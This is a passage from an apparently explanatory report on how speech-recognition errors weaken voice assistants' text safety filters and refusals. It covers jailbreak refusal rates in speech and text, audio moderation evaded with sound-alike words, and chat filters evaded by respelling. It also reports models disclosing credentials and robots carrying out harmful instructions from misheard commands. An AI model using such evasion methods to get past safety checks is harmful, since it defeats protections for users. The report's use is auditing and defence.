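Billa also found that noise hurt the speech-native models more than the cascades, while Choi and colleagues found the opposite. Both used Whisper and background chatter, so the difference probably comes from the speech-native models and the tasks. Choi and colleagues used a newer model, trained it on the commands in text form, and tested short instructions that give a cascade little context for repairing errors. Neither study tested current models. The recovery chance for today's voice assistants could be close to 0.9 in a quiet room, but there is no good reason to assume it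 stays that high in a noisy one.

### Does refusal carry over to speech?

For openly harmful requests, it mostly does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave speech models the same requests as text and as synthetic speech, and used another language model to judge whether they refused. They also tested jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to talk the model out of refusing. These are the English refusal rates for four of the models, using clean speech for the open requests:

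| Model | Open request, text | Open request, speech | Jailbreak, text | Jailbreak, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 24.3% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 17.4% | 47.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

Using Qwen3-Omni's rate for open requests in speech lowers the chance of not refusing from the invented 0.2 to 0.018, and the speech-native total falls from 0.018 to about 0.002. Using Gemini-3-Pro's rate for spoken jailbreaks raises the total to about 0.06. The total therefore varies roughly fortyfold with the chance of not refusing alone, which doesn't depend on phone distance or the transcript.

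Other protections carried over less well from text to speech. When users asked Gemini-3-Pro to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, it disclosed them in 24% of text conversations and 78% of clean spoken ones (English and Chinese combined). *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found modest differences between audio and text that depended on the model. Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio, and Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to text.

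*VoxSafeBench* doesn't test whether models refuse misheard speech. To make sure its clips were intelligible, Wang, Liu and colleagues discarded any clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. The discarded clips are the ones most likely to meet the first condition. The discarded share was higher for some accents, at 9.2% for African English and 6.8% for Indian English. A model that catches only part of a harmful request might refuse less often than the table shows, or more often out of caution.

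A similar gap exists for assistants that act on commands. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 161 vehicle scenarios in which they should not simply have carried out the command, for example because the car was moving or the speaker was a child. GPT-4o and two Gemini models each carried out two or three of the commands (less than 2%). But Afroze and colleagues assumed an accurate transcript. If the transcript is inaccurate, an assistant can do the wrong thing even when nobody has made a forbidden request. For example, Choi and colleagues' cascade received "turn off this room privately" instead of "Turn off the screen brightness" and changed a privacy setting.

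### How far the wake-word analogy goes

Wake-word detection is an unusually simple target for a phonetic search because the detector checks for one short, fixed phrase and gives a yes-or-no answer based on the sound. But a safety filter has to recognise a meaning that people can express in many ways. A search for sound-alikes of one phrase doesn't cover the other wordings, and a developer has to choose which phrases to include before searching.

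A classifier also uses the whole sentence. Suppose a customer asks, "Is Siri better than Alexa at setting timers on my iPhone?" and the recogniser writes "city" for "Siri". A classifier trained to detect questions about competitors' products could still flag the sentence because of "Alexa" and "iPhone". Those words would also help a language model infer what the customer meant, so the requests the assistant can recover most easily are also among the easiest for a classifier to catch.

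The strongest argument against using the search on a classifier is that phone distance is best at finding small changes, which usually leave the rest of the sentence intact. An error large enough to hide the whole meaning will often be too far from the original for the search to find, as most accidental triggers were. A small change can still hide the meaning when the sentence depends on one word, as in the question about the Qing dynasty.

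The wake-word results are more relevant to over-blocking, which requires only that the recogniser write a forbidden phrase and the filter block it. For any given pair, this is less likely than a miss, because recognisers tend to output common words and "city" is more common than "Siri". But innocent requests are far more numerous. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden, and the system mishears and blocks one innocent request in 10,000 (all invented numbers). It will block about 100 innocent requests a day and, at the speech-native rate of 0.018, answer about two forbidden ones.

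The strongest argument for the search is that averages can hide blind spots. An error rate of 0.2 could mean that the recogniser gets every listed name wrong a fifth of the time, or that it gets one name in five wrong every time. In the second case, a word-list filter would never work for the misheard names, however many people asked about them. Kumar and colleagues found errors almost this consistent in Alexa's transcripts, most of them close enough in sound for a phonetic search to find. A search that takes a few seconds of computing could shortlist such names for testing.

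The analogy with wake words is also closest for word lists, because each entry is a short, fixed phrase and the filter gives a yes-or-no answer. If the recogniser changes the listed word, the filter passes the request unless the new text happens to contain another entry, so the second probability in the table rises from 0.5 to nearly 1. In a speech-native assistant, that doubles the chance of a harmful miss to 0.036.

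The assistant's own refusals may not help either. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but not to avoid one customer's competitors. If the assistant has no other instruction to avoid Siri, it will almost always answer, and the chance of a miss becomes 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18, ten times the figure in the first calculation. A developer can reduce that chance by putting the rule in the assistant's instructions as well as on the word list, since the assistant then has a chance to apply it to what it heard.

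## How do transcription errors change what a text filter catches?

A search by phone distance can predict only errors in which the recogniser writes something that sounds like what the speaker said. Recognisers also drop or repeat words, correct grammar and fill in mumbled words, sometimes wrongly. Any of these changes can hide a request from a text filter, and most have little to do with how alike two phrases sound.

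The hand-checked transcripts of Harrington and colleagues are a good guide to how often each type of error occurs in natural speech. Their Whisper variant made 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of what the 13 speakers said. The examples in this table all come from their recordings:

| Type of error | Said | Written | Can phone distance predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near substitution | "catchment" | "Catharine" | Partly |
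| Shifted word boundary | "Eccleshill" | "a cool little" | Partly, if the search covers phrases |
| Homophone | "brakes" | "breaks" | It finds the pair, but not which word the recogniser will write |
| Unrelated substitution | "disabled" | "several" | No |
| Dropped words | "haven't had the thrill of putting lights on" | "haven't had the" | No |
| Added words | "York" | "New York" | No |

Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, and just over two-thirds of these substitutions sounded similar or identical to the original. A search that listed every sound-alike would therefore have predicted only about 40% of the errors. This figure slightly understates the method's usefulness, because many of the remaining errors were dropped words such as "um" and "the", which rarely matter for filtering.

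### How close is "similar"?

In another way, 40% is too generous. Harrington and colleagues counted two words as similar if they shared some phones and had a comparable syllable structure. Here are the unweighted edit distances for four of their examples, divided by the number of phones in the spoken word:

| Said | Written | Their rating | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | breaks | Identical | 0 |
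| catchment | Catharine | Some similarity | 0.57 |
| prompt | problem | Some similarity | 0.67 |
| disabled | several | Little or none | 0.75 |

"Problem" is four edits from "prompt". A great many English words are within three edits of "prompt", and an unweighted search would rank all of them above "problem". A manageable shortlist would therefore leave out many of the errors that count as similar here.

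Graded weights would recover some of them. In one recording, "British Gas" became "British cars". In these speakers' accents "cars" has no R sound, so G, AE, S became K, AA, Z. All three phones differ, which makes the plain distance 1.0, higher than for "several" in place of "disabled". But G and K differ only in voicing, as do S and Z, and both vowels are open, so weights based on phonetic features would give the two words a smaller distance.

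The choice of pronunciation dictionary also affects the measured distance between phrases. The recogniser wrote "some of us" when a speaker said "summer's". With American pronunciations, the change takes four edits to a five-phone word, a distance of 0.80. Without the American R, it takes three, a distance of 0.60. A developer who used the CMU dictionary for customers in Leicester would overestimate some distances and overlook errors those customers are likely to encounter.

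A shifted word boundary can make a word list miss a term even when the recogniser gets nearly every phone right. The same speaker who mentioned British Gas also mentioned NPower, an energy company, and the recogniser wrote "and power". The D of "and" is usually dropped in speech, which leaves the two differing by a single vowel. A rival energy company with "NPower" on its word list would have missed the name. A phone search handles this sort of error well if it looks for phrases as well as single words.

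### Homophones and spelling

If two words have the same phones, the recogniser can only use context to choose between them. This usually works, but the recogniser wrote "They're seek" for "They're Sikh", although "seek" makes no sense there.

A filter that matches spellings can also miss names when a recogniser gets the sound right but the letters wrong. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recognisers transcribe San Francisco street names. It accepted "Servantes" for "Cervantes" and "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez" as correct, which is sensible for a study of mishearing, but a word list with only the official spellings would miss both. Such a filter can therefore miss a larger share of names than the recogniser's error rate suggests.

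The developer can add the alternative spellings of a name without blocking many unrelated requests, because few people use "Servantes" to mean anything else. Ordinary homophones are harder to handle. If a garage added "breaks" to its filter to catch mistranscriptions of "brakes", it would also block customers asking about tea breaks.

### Missing and invented words

More than half of the deletions in the British recordings were function words such as pronouns and "the", and another fifth were hesitations or fillers. The remaining 24% or so, nearly 120 deletions, were nouns, verbs and other content words. The recogniser replaced about 385 content words, so it left out roughly one for every three it replaced.

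In the worst case, eleven seconds of speech (around 50 words) was missing from the transcript. The filter can't catch a listed name that falls in a gap like that. In a cascade, the assistant doesn't receive the missing words either, but a speech-native assistant still has the recording.

Phone distance can't show which words the recogniser is likely to drop. If all phones have equal weight, every word in the dictionary is the same distance from silence, regardless of its length or sounds. With the published factors from the smart-speaker study, that distance is 1.30. For "Siri", deleting all four phones gives 4 × 1.30, which is then divided by four. If the developer swaps the insertion and deletion factors, which makes more sense when looking for misses, the distance falls to 0.24. That puts silence closer to "Siri" than "city" is, at 0.37. How people speak is a better clue, as around 30%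 of the deletions occurred where a speaker hesitated, repeated something or broke off.

Recognisers also produce words that nobody said. Harrington and colleagues found only one error resembling a hallucination, a fifteen-word utterance that appeared twice, and such repetition makes little difference to a filter. The recogniser's handling of unclear speech is more worrying. In 69 places, the researchers could not work out what the speakers had said, even after several rounds of listening. The recogniser wrote something for 57 of these and left out the other 12 without marking a gap. A filter would receive the guesses as ordinary text and could pass or block a request based on words that may be wrong.

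An overall accuracy score is a poor guide to this risk. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) compared speech recognisers for use in robots and found that some invented text considerably more often than others, despite similar scores on standard benchmarks.

Some small transcription errors reverse the meaning of a sentence. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", an error that would not change what a word list catches but could change a classifier's score.

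### When the common word wins

Miller and Nicely's table of mishearings in noise gives a way to estimate how far a speech recogniser's bias towards common words can outweigh the audio. Their listeners heard D for 53% of spoken Ds and 1.4% of spoken Ts. They were therefore about 39 times as likely to hear D when the speaker said D as when the speaker said T.

Suppose a recogniser identifies sounds no more accurately than those listeners, and a customer says "Dell", the computer company. Even if the first sound seems to be a D, the recogniser should write "tell" whenever "tell" is more than 39 times as likely as "Dell" in that position. It probably is when the word is said on its own. But hardly anyone says "tell" after "my laptop is made by", so there the recogniser should write "Dell".

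In this noise, the listeners heard 31% of spoken Gs and 31% of spoken Ds as G, so hearing a G doesn't indicate which of the two was spoken. If a recogniser with the same error rates had to choose between two words that differed only in those phones, it would write the more common one, even if it had detected a G.

This preference rules out some of the candidates that a phone search ranks highest. "Hay Syria" sounds very close to "hey Siri", but a recogniser would hardly ever output it. If someone said "hay Syria", perhaps while reading out a list of exports, the recogniser would probably output "hey Siri", and a filter with "Siri" on its list would block an innocent remark.

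Transcription also creates errors that the search would not rank highly. In the British recordings, "Bradford" turned into "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile". Changing "Bradford" to "Brazil" takes five edits to a seven-phone name, a distance of 0.71. A sentence about Urdu lessons in Bradford became "You can do it in Brazil", which is good English and shows no sign of a mistake. Of the substitutions, 26.5% likewise made sense and sounded plausible but changed the meaning.

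People also have trouble spotting these errors. Harrington and colleagues mention a pilot study in which fewer than half of the reviewers checking transcripts corrected misheard place names and pronouns, even with good audio. A company that relied on staff to read transcripts and find what its filter had missed would probably overlook many of these errors.

The errors were also inconsistent. The recogniser transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once out of three. A word list containing "Bradford" would have caught the name most of the time, so a developer who tested it with a single recording might well have concluded that it always worked.

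### Names are the weak point

The street-name study measured this problem on a larger scale, again with natural speech. Zhou and colleagues asked 78 people in the US to record the sentence "I'm on ..." with each of 29 San Francisco street names, then ran the recordings through 15 recognisers from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the recognisers mistranscribed 44% of the names. A word-list filter for those names would have missed at least that proportion.

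The usual measure of accuracy counts every word equally, so it hides many of the errors that matter to a filter. The large version of Whisper got 14% of all words wrong but 27% of the street names. If a recogniser transcribes "I'm on Font" as "I'm on Bont", it still gets the two easy words out of three right, but a filter looking for "Font" will miss it.

Zhou and colleagues then gave some of the recognisers more context. A prompt to expect an address made almost no difference, although it made them more likely to output some street name. Supplying all 29 names raised the average accuracy to 76%. The remaining errors are particularly relevant to phone distance, because the recognisers had a short list and still chose the wrong name or transcribed it incorrectly. But no real service would have such a short list of streets, and the researchers intended this only as an upper limit on what context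 could achieve.

A misheard name can also prevent an assistant from finding the information it needs. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested this on questions that require facts from several documents, such as which of two films had the older director. Bao turned 1,000 questions from each of three test sets into synthetic speech in each of four accents (American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian). Whisper transcribed the 12,000 recordings, and four systems tried to answer from the transcripts. The simplest system searched for relevant passages once. The most complex used a network of linked names and searched repeatedly, basing each new query on what it had already found.

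The complex system's score fell more than the simple system's when the input was speech. On one test set, the complex system's score for matching the correct answer fell by 0.195, from 0.645 with the original text to 0.450 with the Nigerian-accented transcripts. The simple system's score fell by 0.137, from 0.468 to 0.331. Across the three sets, the drop was 36% to 67% larger for the complex system. The complex system was still more accurate overall, so the result is no reason to prefer the simpler one.

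Names were again the main cause. In the same test set, 87% to 96% of the questions that a system answered correctly from text but not from speech had at least one corrupted name. With the Nigerian voice, for example, the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" became "Honourable Peter Vijay". The complex system based its next search on the wrong name and dropped "Vijay", the only part Whisper had transcribed correctly. A filter that looked up names in a catalogue before deciding whether to block a request would have the same weakness.

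Bao tried two simple repairs. The first transcribed each question five times with different amounts of randomness and searched with all the versions. This recovered almost none of the loss (between −2.2% and 2.5%). Whisper had not produced the right name on another attempt, which suggests that many of the errors were stable. The second repair replaced each name in the transcript with the closest-sounding name in the documents, using a code related to Metaphone and then edit distance. This is a phone search in reverse, and it recovered between 4% and 11%.

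This result is discouraging for phone distance, but the test was demanding. The program could correct only words it still recognised as names, and the documents contained many other names it could choose by mistake. A developer protecting a few dozen brand names would have an easier task.

### Uneven errors mean uneven filtering

In the street-name study, the recognisers correctly transcribed 64% of the names spoken by people whose primary language was English and 46% of those spoken by people with a different primary language. A word list would have missed at least 36% of the names spoken by the first group and 54% of those spoken by the second. The groups were small, with 19 people who named only English as a primary language and ten who did not name it. In a second set of recordings, 97 people, none of whom had English as their only primary language, read street names from 12 American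 cities. The Whisper models' average accuracy on these recordings was about 24%.

If a recogniser makes more mistakes with someone's speech, the filter will miss more of that person's requests that it should block, and it may also block more of their harmless ones because a misheard word matches one on the list. The street-name study measured only the first kind of error, because every recording contained a name.

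Newer recognisers have not reliably closed this gap. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recorded speech. For each set, they compared a standard accent, American or southern British, with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. These gaps are larger than they would be for a typical speaker with a minority accent, because each comparison used the accent with the most errors.

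The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, it had started to grow again, and with the newest recogniser it was back at its average for the whole period. For some accents, the word error rate rose by up to 65 points from one generation of recognisers to the next, while results for standard American English stayed good. A company that upgraded its recogniser and checked only the overall error rate could make its filter much worse for some customers without noticing.

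Synthetic speech can hide these differences. When Zhou and colleagues copied a German speaker's voice with the speech synthesiser XTTS, the copy sounded like the speaker but had an American accent. Bao used voices designed to have particular accents, but even those may have been too easy to transcribe. Whisper got 17.1% of the words wrong in the hardest set of synthetic Nigerian speech, compared with 28.9% in 500 recordings of real Nigerian speakers. The synthetic and real speech contained different sentences, so accent may not explain the whole difference. Whisper also got at least one name wrong in 52% of the real utterances that included a name.

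### A small error rate and a large drop in scores

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) compared the scores that a model gave to the same conversations in correct text and in Whisper's transcripts. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity, and XTTS converted the new turn to speech. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with exactly one unsafe turn. In a sample of 160 dialogues, listeners recognised about 97% of the unsafe ones but also marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe.

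Several AI models then scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One of them, a small version of Meta's Llama, reads only text, so it is the closest to an ordinary text filter. Ivry and Watanabe calculated how far this model's average score fell below that of the safe originals at each of the five severity levels, and called the smallest drop its "sensitivity". They also checked how often it put pairs of severity levels in the right order.

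| Text given to Llama | Words wrong in unsafe turns | Sensitivity | Severity pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | None | 0.457 | 94% |
| Whisper Large | 1.95% | 0.282 | 92% |
| Whisper Base | 5.27% | 0.288 | 92% |

Fewer than one word in 50 was wrong in Whisper's better transcripts, yet sensitivity fell by 38%. Llama still distinguished more severe content from less severe content, but the gap between safe and unsafe content narrowed.

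Sensitivity is the difference between the average scores of safe and unsafe dialogues, so the 38% figure doesn't mean 38% more missed dialogues. The effect on a filter depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Suppose the safe dialogues score 0.80 on average (an invented figure). The unsafe ones at the hardest level would then average 0.34 with correct text and 0.52 with Whisper Large. A filter that blocked anything below 0.5 would block a typical unsafe dialogue with correct text but pass it with Whisper Large's transcript. With a threshold of 0.6, it would block the dialogue in both cases.

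Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few words carry most of the evidence that a turn is unsafe, so a small error can remove it. This is plausible, and the recognisers did make more errors in unsafe turns than in safe ones, where Whisper Base got 3.01% of words wrong. But mishearing alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. If a turn has 20 words and errors are independent, Whisper Large would make a mistake in about a third of turns. Even if each of those mistakes removed all the evidence in its turn, sensitivity would fall by only about a third, less than the observed 38%. Whisper Base would make a mistake in about two-thirds of turns, but its drop was no larger.

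Something common to both sets of transcripts, such as punctuation or how they divide a conversation into turns, probably contributed. Llama may also have scored the safe dialogues lower when it received a transcript, which would reduce the sensitivity even if no unsafe dialogue scored higher.

Results for other models support this. With correct text, MiniCPM, a small model that accepts audio, had a sensitivity of −0.127, meaning that for at least one level of severity it rated the unsafe dialogues as safer than the originals. With Whisper Large's transcripts, its sensitivity rose to 0.226. Getting words wrong shouldn't make a model better at recognising unsafe content, so the change must come mostly from how the model uses its rating scale. The sensitivity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.08 to 0.015, and the share of severity pairs it put in the right order fell from 100% to 40%.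 When it received the audio along with the transcript, it ordered 80% correctly.

A threshold that a developer chooses on clean text may therefore be wrong for transcripts, even accurate ones. These recordings were also easy to transcribe. They contained synthetic speech, some of it from the same synthesiser that had removed the German accent, and Whisper's error rate on them was a fraction of its rate on natural conversation.

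### Errors that reach the assistant

Transcription errors can also weaken an assistant's own refusals. In *When Robots Mishear Us* (2026), Jia and Lemon added simulated recognition errors to two existing sets of safety tests for AI-controlled robots, SafeAgentBench and POEX. They found that errors could lead the models to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Some errors kept the basic structure of an instruction but made it more ambiguous.

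This matters because *VoxSafeBench*, the main comparison of refusals in text and speech, excluded recordings that Whisper transcribed badly. Simulated errors let researchers give a model the same instruction with and without a mistake, so any change in its behaviour is due to the mistake. They can't show how often a real recogniser would make that error, or whether a filter placed in front of the robot would have caught the instruction.

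A speech-native assistant avoids the recogniser's errors but still mishears things itself. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents that take in audio directly, compared the same tasks in speech and in text. The agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail in 32% of the spoken runs, compared with 2% of the text runs. The misheard details included digits in postcodes, characters in order numbers and the spelling of names.

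Names are therefore hard for the assistant as well as the recogniser. When a forbidden request depends on a name rather than an ordinary word, a speech-native assistant is less likely to understand what the filter missed, so the 0.9 chance of recovery in the earlier calculation is probably too high for such requests. The assistant may still act, but on the wrong order or for the wrong customer.

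## What happened when moderation systems were tested with sound-alike wording?

The closest published test of sound-alike wording against real filters is MTAM, a framework that Wang and colleagues built for their 2025 paper on audio moderation. They took clips that commercial products had flagged, altered them in more than a dozen ways and resubmitted them. When the change was a sound-alike word, the products failed to flag about a third of the clips.

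These products moderate what people post on platforms, and none of them is a voice assistant's filter. In many of the altered clips, the speaker actually said the wrong word, so the test only partly measures mishearing.

### Metamorphic testing

Testing a filter usually requires someone to label every input with the correct verdict. Metamorphic testing doesn't need these labels. The tester submits an input, then resubmits it with a change that shouldn't affect the verdict. If the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. For example, a filter that blocks "Is Siri any good?" should still block it when a customer says it a little louder.

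To find realistic changes, Wang and colleagues collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok that users seemed to have disguised. Twenty annotators checked them, and 1,603 passed. They derived 14 kinds of change from these clips. Twelve alter the sound, such as its speed or pitch. The other two are substituting sound-alike words and inserting pauses and repetitions.

The researchers tested two products on English (Gladia and AssemblyAI), three on Chinese (Baidu, Nextdata and Tencent) and one academic model. For each type of content, they generated 100 synthetic clips and kept those that the product flagged, which left between 33 and 99 clips. The error rate is the share of altered clips that the product did not flag.

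This method leaves out clips that a product misses even when they are unaltered. Baidu flagged only 50 of the 100 unaltered spam clips, and sound-alike wording got 15 of those 50 through. Baidu would therefore have missed 65 of the 100 clips, including 50 that needed no alteration.

### A third of the clips got through

These are the error rates for sound-alike substitution, next to each product's average for all kinds of change:

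| System | Abuse | Sexual content | Spam | Average, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia | 46% | 35% | not tested | 39% |
| AssemblyAI | 40% | 13% | not tested | 18% |
| Baidu | 40% | 38% | 30% | 35% |
| Nextdata | 17% | 13% | 23% | 17% |
| Tencent | not tested | 91% | 38% | 51% |
| Academic model | 29% | 30% | not tested | 46% or 49% |

(The paper gives two figures for the academic model. Its averages for most of the products are also slightly higher than its detailed results imply. Tencent's, for instance, come to 46%.)

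The twelve commercial results for sound-alikes averaged 35%. Simple changes to the sound averaged 15%. Effects that combine several such changes averaged 37% but ranged from 2% to 80%. Pauses and repetitions, tested only in Chinese, averaged 21%.

Sound-alikes were less effective than the strongest audio effects, but every product missed at least 13% of the sound-alike clips. Only one audio effect had a higher minimum miss rate. AssemblyAI's results for abuse are the clearest sign that wording is a separate weakness. It missed fewer than 10% of clips under eight of the eleven changes to the sound, but 40% with sound-alikes.

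Tencent's 91% calls for more caution. The paper lists 53 starting clips for that test, but the unrounded figure, 90.9%, matches 30 out of 33 clips and no whole number out of 53. Tencent's spam figure also matches a small sample, 5 out of 13, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 64%.

The clips also aren't independent. Wang and colleagues replaced only the 20 most characteristic words in each collection of text, so one substitute could appear in many clips. A product that failed to recognise that substitute would make the same error each time, so just a few words could produce a high error rate.

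### Wrong words and accents

The substitutes came from handmade lists. For Chinese, native speakers proposed alternatives and the one with the most votes was used. Nobody measured how far each substitute was from the original in phones (individual speech sounds). The results therefore can't show whether close sound-alikes got through more often than distant ones, which is the relationship a phone-distance search depends on.

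A speech synthesiser then read the altered text aloud. If the text has "city" in place of "Siri", the recording contains "city", and a recogniser that transcribes it as "city" is correct. As with the nickname earlier, this tests whether the filter can identify the intended meaning from an accurate transcript.

The English tests also used accented voices, which Wang and colleagues counted under the same heading. An accented clip still contains the original word, so if the recogniser writes something else, it has really misheard. The English figures (13% to 46%) therefore mix the two events. The paper doesn't give the proportions, and it reports only the verdicts, not the transcripts that would have separated the two.

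An exact homophone, such as "serial" for "cereal", sounds the same as the original word, so a product that receives only the audio cannot tell which one was in the script. The errors must come mostly from near matches and accents, or from differences in how the synthesiser read the sentence.

Moderation on a platform has failed if other people understand the clip. For a miss to be harmful in an assistant, the model must also understand the clip and agree to answer. MTAM doesn't measure either, so its 35% can't be used as the rate of harmful misses.

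### Did the sound-alike clips stay toxic?

A changed verdict is an error only if the altered clip still means the same thing. Three annotators rated 2,000 randomly chosen clips on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.91 for toxicity, 4.29 for how recognisable the clips were and 4.07 for how closely the changes matched what real users do. The annotators agreed closely. They heard each clip without its original.

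Wang and colleagues don't break these ratings down by kind of change, so the sound-alike clips could have scored well below the rest without moving the average much. Those clips replace some of the original words, whereas clips with added echo keep them all.

The overall average limits how low the sound-alikes' toxicity ratings could have been. If sound-alikes made up one in 13 of the 2,000 rated clips, there were about 150 of them. An average of 4.91 means that all the clips together fell 180 points short of a perfect score of 5 each. Even if the sound-alikes accounted for the entire shortfall, they would still have averaged 3.8 for toxicity, so most of them probably stayed toxic.

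The recognisability scores do not establish that listeners could recover the original word. Their total shortfall was 1,420 points, which is more than enough for every sound-alike clip to have received the lowest score. A clip can also sound toxic because of the words around the substitute. The annotators knew they were judging toxic speech, which would have helped them guess the original word.

### Retraining on the altered clips

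Wang and colleagues also retrained an open voice-safety model from Roblox, a games platform popular with children, on some of the altered clips. They then tested it on others. For sound-alikes, these were the results:

| Type of clip | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 95% | 12% |
| Sexual content | 42% | 2% |
| Harmless speech | 2% | 7% |

Misses fell sharply, but there were a few more false alarms. The percentages fit 60 clips of each type, so the model wrongly flagged four harmless clips, up from one.

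Part of the gain from retraining was unrelated to sound-alikes. Beforehand, the model missed 20% of insults and 35% of sexual clips even under a change that had never altered the academic model's classification in the main test, so it would probably have missed those clips without the change too.

The sound-alike clips came in three versions, one with substituted words and two with accents (Indian and Singaporean). The retrained model missed seven of 60 insults. If all seven were among the 20 with substituted words, it missed 35% of that group.

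The test's most serious limit is that it used the same kinds of change as the training. Wang and colleagues divided the clips by kind of change and type of content, not by word, so the same substitutes probably appeared in both sets. A model could do well on the test by learning the list and still miss a substitute that isn't on it. Chen and colleagues' retrained wake-word detector improved on words outside its training list, but it had only one phrase to learn.

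### Respelled words in text chat

Researchers have used altered wording to test text filters more often than audio filters. In Wang's *MTTM*, the 2023 forerunner of MTAM, the highest error rates on altered text were 84% for Google's moderation product, 83% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the tool that checks chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. The researchers set up private channels and used chatbots to send hateful and harmless messages through them. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages.

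The moderation system seemed to work much like a list of banned words. When the researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, the system blocked all of them. It also blocked more than 89% of a set of educational or supportive sentences that contained sensitive phrases.

The respelling test used 50 sensitive phrases. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a sentence with the phrase intact and six more that each disguised it in a different way. AutoMod blocked all the intact versions. It blocked 42% of the sentences where the new spelling kept the pronunciation, and between 0% and 22% for each of the other five disguises. AutoMod caught nearly every disguised form of some very common slurs, so it must have done worse than average on the other phrases.

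Respelling and mishearing both defeat a filter that looks for exact words, but they produce different kinds of text. Typing "Siree" for "Siri" produces an unusual spelling, which a filter that tolerates small spelling differences can catch. If someone reads "Siree" aloud, the recogniser will probably write "Siri", so the respelling no longer hides the word. When a recogniser mishears "Siri" as "city", the result is a correctly spelled, common word, so tolerance for small spelling differences won't help. The two overlap mainly when a recogniser misspells a name, such as writing "Servantes" for "Cervantes".

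The difference is smaller in Chinese, where people can replace a character with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. The replacement is an ordinary character, as it would be in a recogniser's error. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) cites audits of Chinese social media in which such near-homophones were the most common way to get around moderation. Tests of Chinese text filters may therefore be a better guide to mishearing than tests of English ones, although people disguising a message, unlike a recogniser, choose replacements they expect readers to decode.

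That intention was obvious in Roblox chat. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million messages from four games. Roblox had masked all or part of 4% of these messages. They also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose chat Roblox had repeatedly masked. These users tried six techniques, including altered spelling, often right after the filter had masked an earlier attempt.

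The study doesn't give a success rate for respelling. Kaushik and colleagues picked users who had already been in trouble with the filter, and stopped reading once new messages revealed no new techniques. The study does show that people adapt their wording to a filter's feedback, which doesn't happen with accidental mishearings. A fixed list of respellings would therefore understate how many messages eventually get through.

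### No direct test on an assistant

No published study appears to have used a phone-distance search to test a voice assistant's safety filter. Researchers have used such searches on other parts of voice assistants and have tested assistants' safety in other ways.

The search has worked well on the names of Alexa's voice apps, which Amazon calls skills. *SkillVet* (2021) used the CMU dictionary to convert the names to phonetic transcriptions and measured each one's distance from its nearest neighbour. In the US store, 3,215 skills had a neighbour within 0.1. *SkillFence* (2022) then tested whether Alexa confuses names like these. Alexa opened the wrong skill 30 times in trials with synthetic speech and 13 times with human speech, mostly when the two names sounded similar. It never opened the wrong skill when the names were more than 400 apart on the study's own scale.

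That is better evidence for phone distance than most of the smart-speaker results, because these requests went through Alexa's full recogniser. But Alexa was choosing from a list of registered names, whereas a recogniser transcribing an ordinary request can output almost any words.

The nearest recent work is *When Helpful Context Leaks* (2026), which concerns privacy. It tests whether a word from a developer's list of hints to the recogniser appears in a transcript when the speaker said something similar-sounding. To find pairs, the researchers compared each spoken word with the words in the CMU dictionary by phone-level edit distance. They required both words to start with the same phone, which keeps the search small but would exclude errors such as "Bont" for "Font". They knew of no existing dataset that could test for this kind of leak, so they built their own.

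Two safety benchmarks for speech models change the voice or the background sound, but neither replaces a word with one that sounds like it. *VoxSafeBench* keeps the wording of some requests and changes the speaker to a child, slurs the speech or adds a child's voice in the background. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) combined harmful-sounding speech with background noise that makes it innocent, such as the sounds of a game or an emergency. The twelve models they tested wrongly refused between 18% and 66% of these clips. Both benchmarks test the model's own refusals, without a separate text filter in front of it.

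## How could a developer audit a filter with this search?

A developer can run the audit on a harmless stand-in, a test filter that blocks made-up brand names. The audit tests whether phone distance identifies the names that get past the filter, and the answer could well be no. All results in the example below are invented.

### A filter for made-up brands

Suppose the developer invents 2,000 brands and puts their names on the test filter's word list. One is Purple Kernel, a popcorn company. A word list matches text without regard to meaning, so a misheard "Purple Kernel" gets through the same way a misheard dangerous phrase does. Testing with made-up names can't show whether the assistant would refuse a harmful request, because nobody has trained it to refuse questions about popcorn. The developer also learns little about a classifier trained on harmful content.

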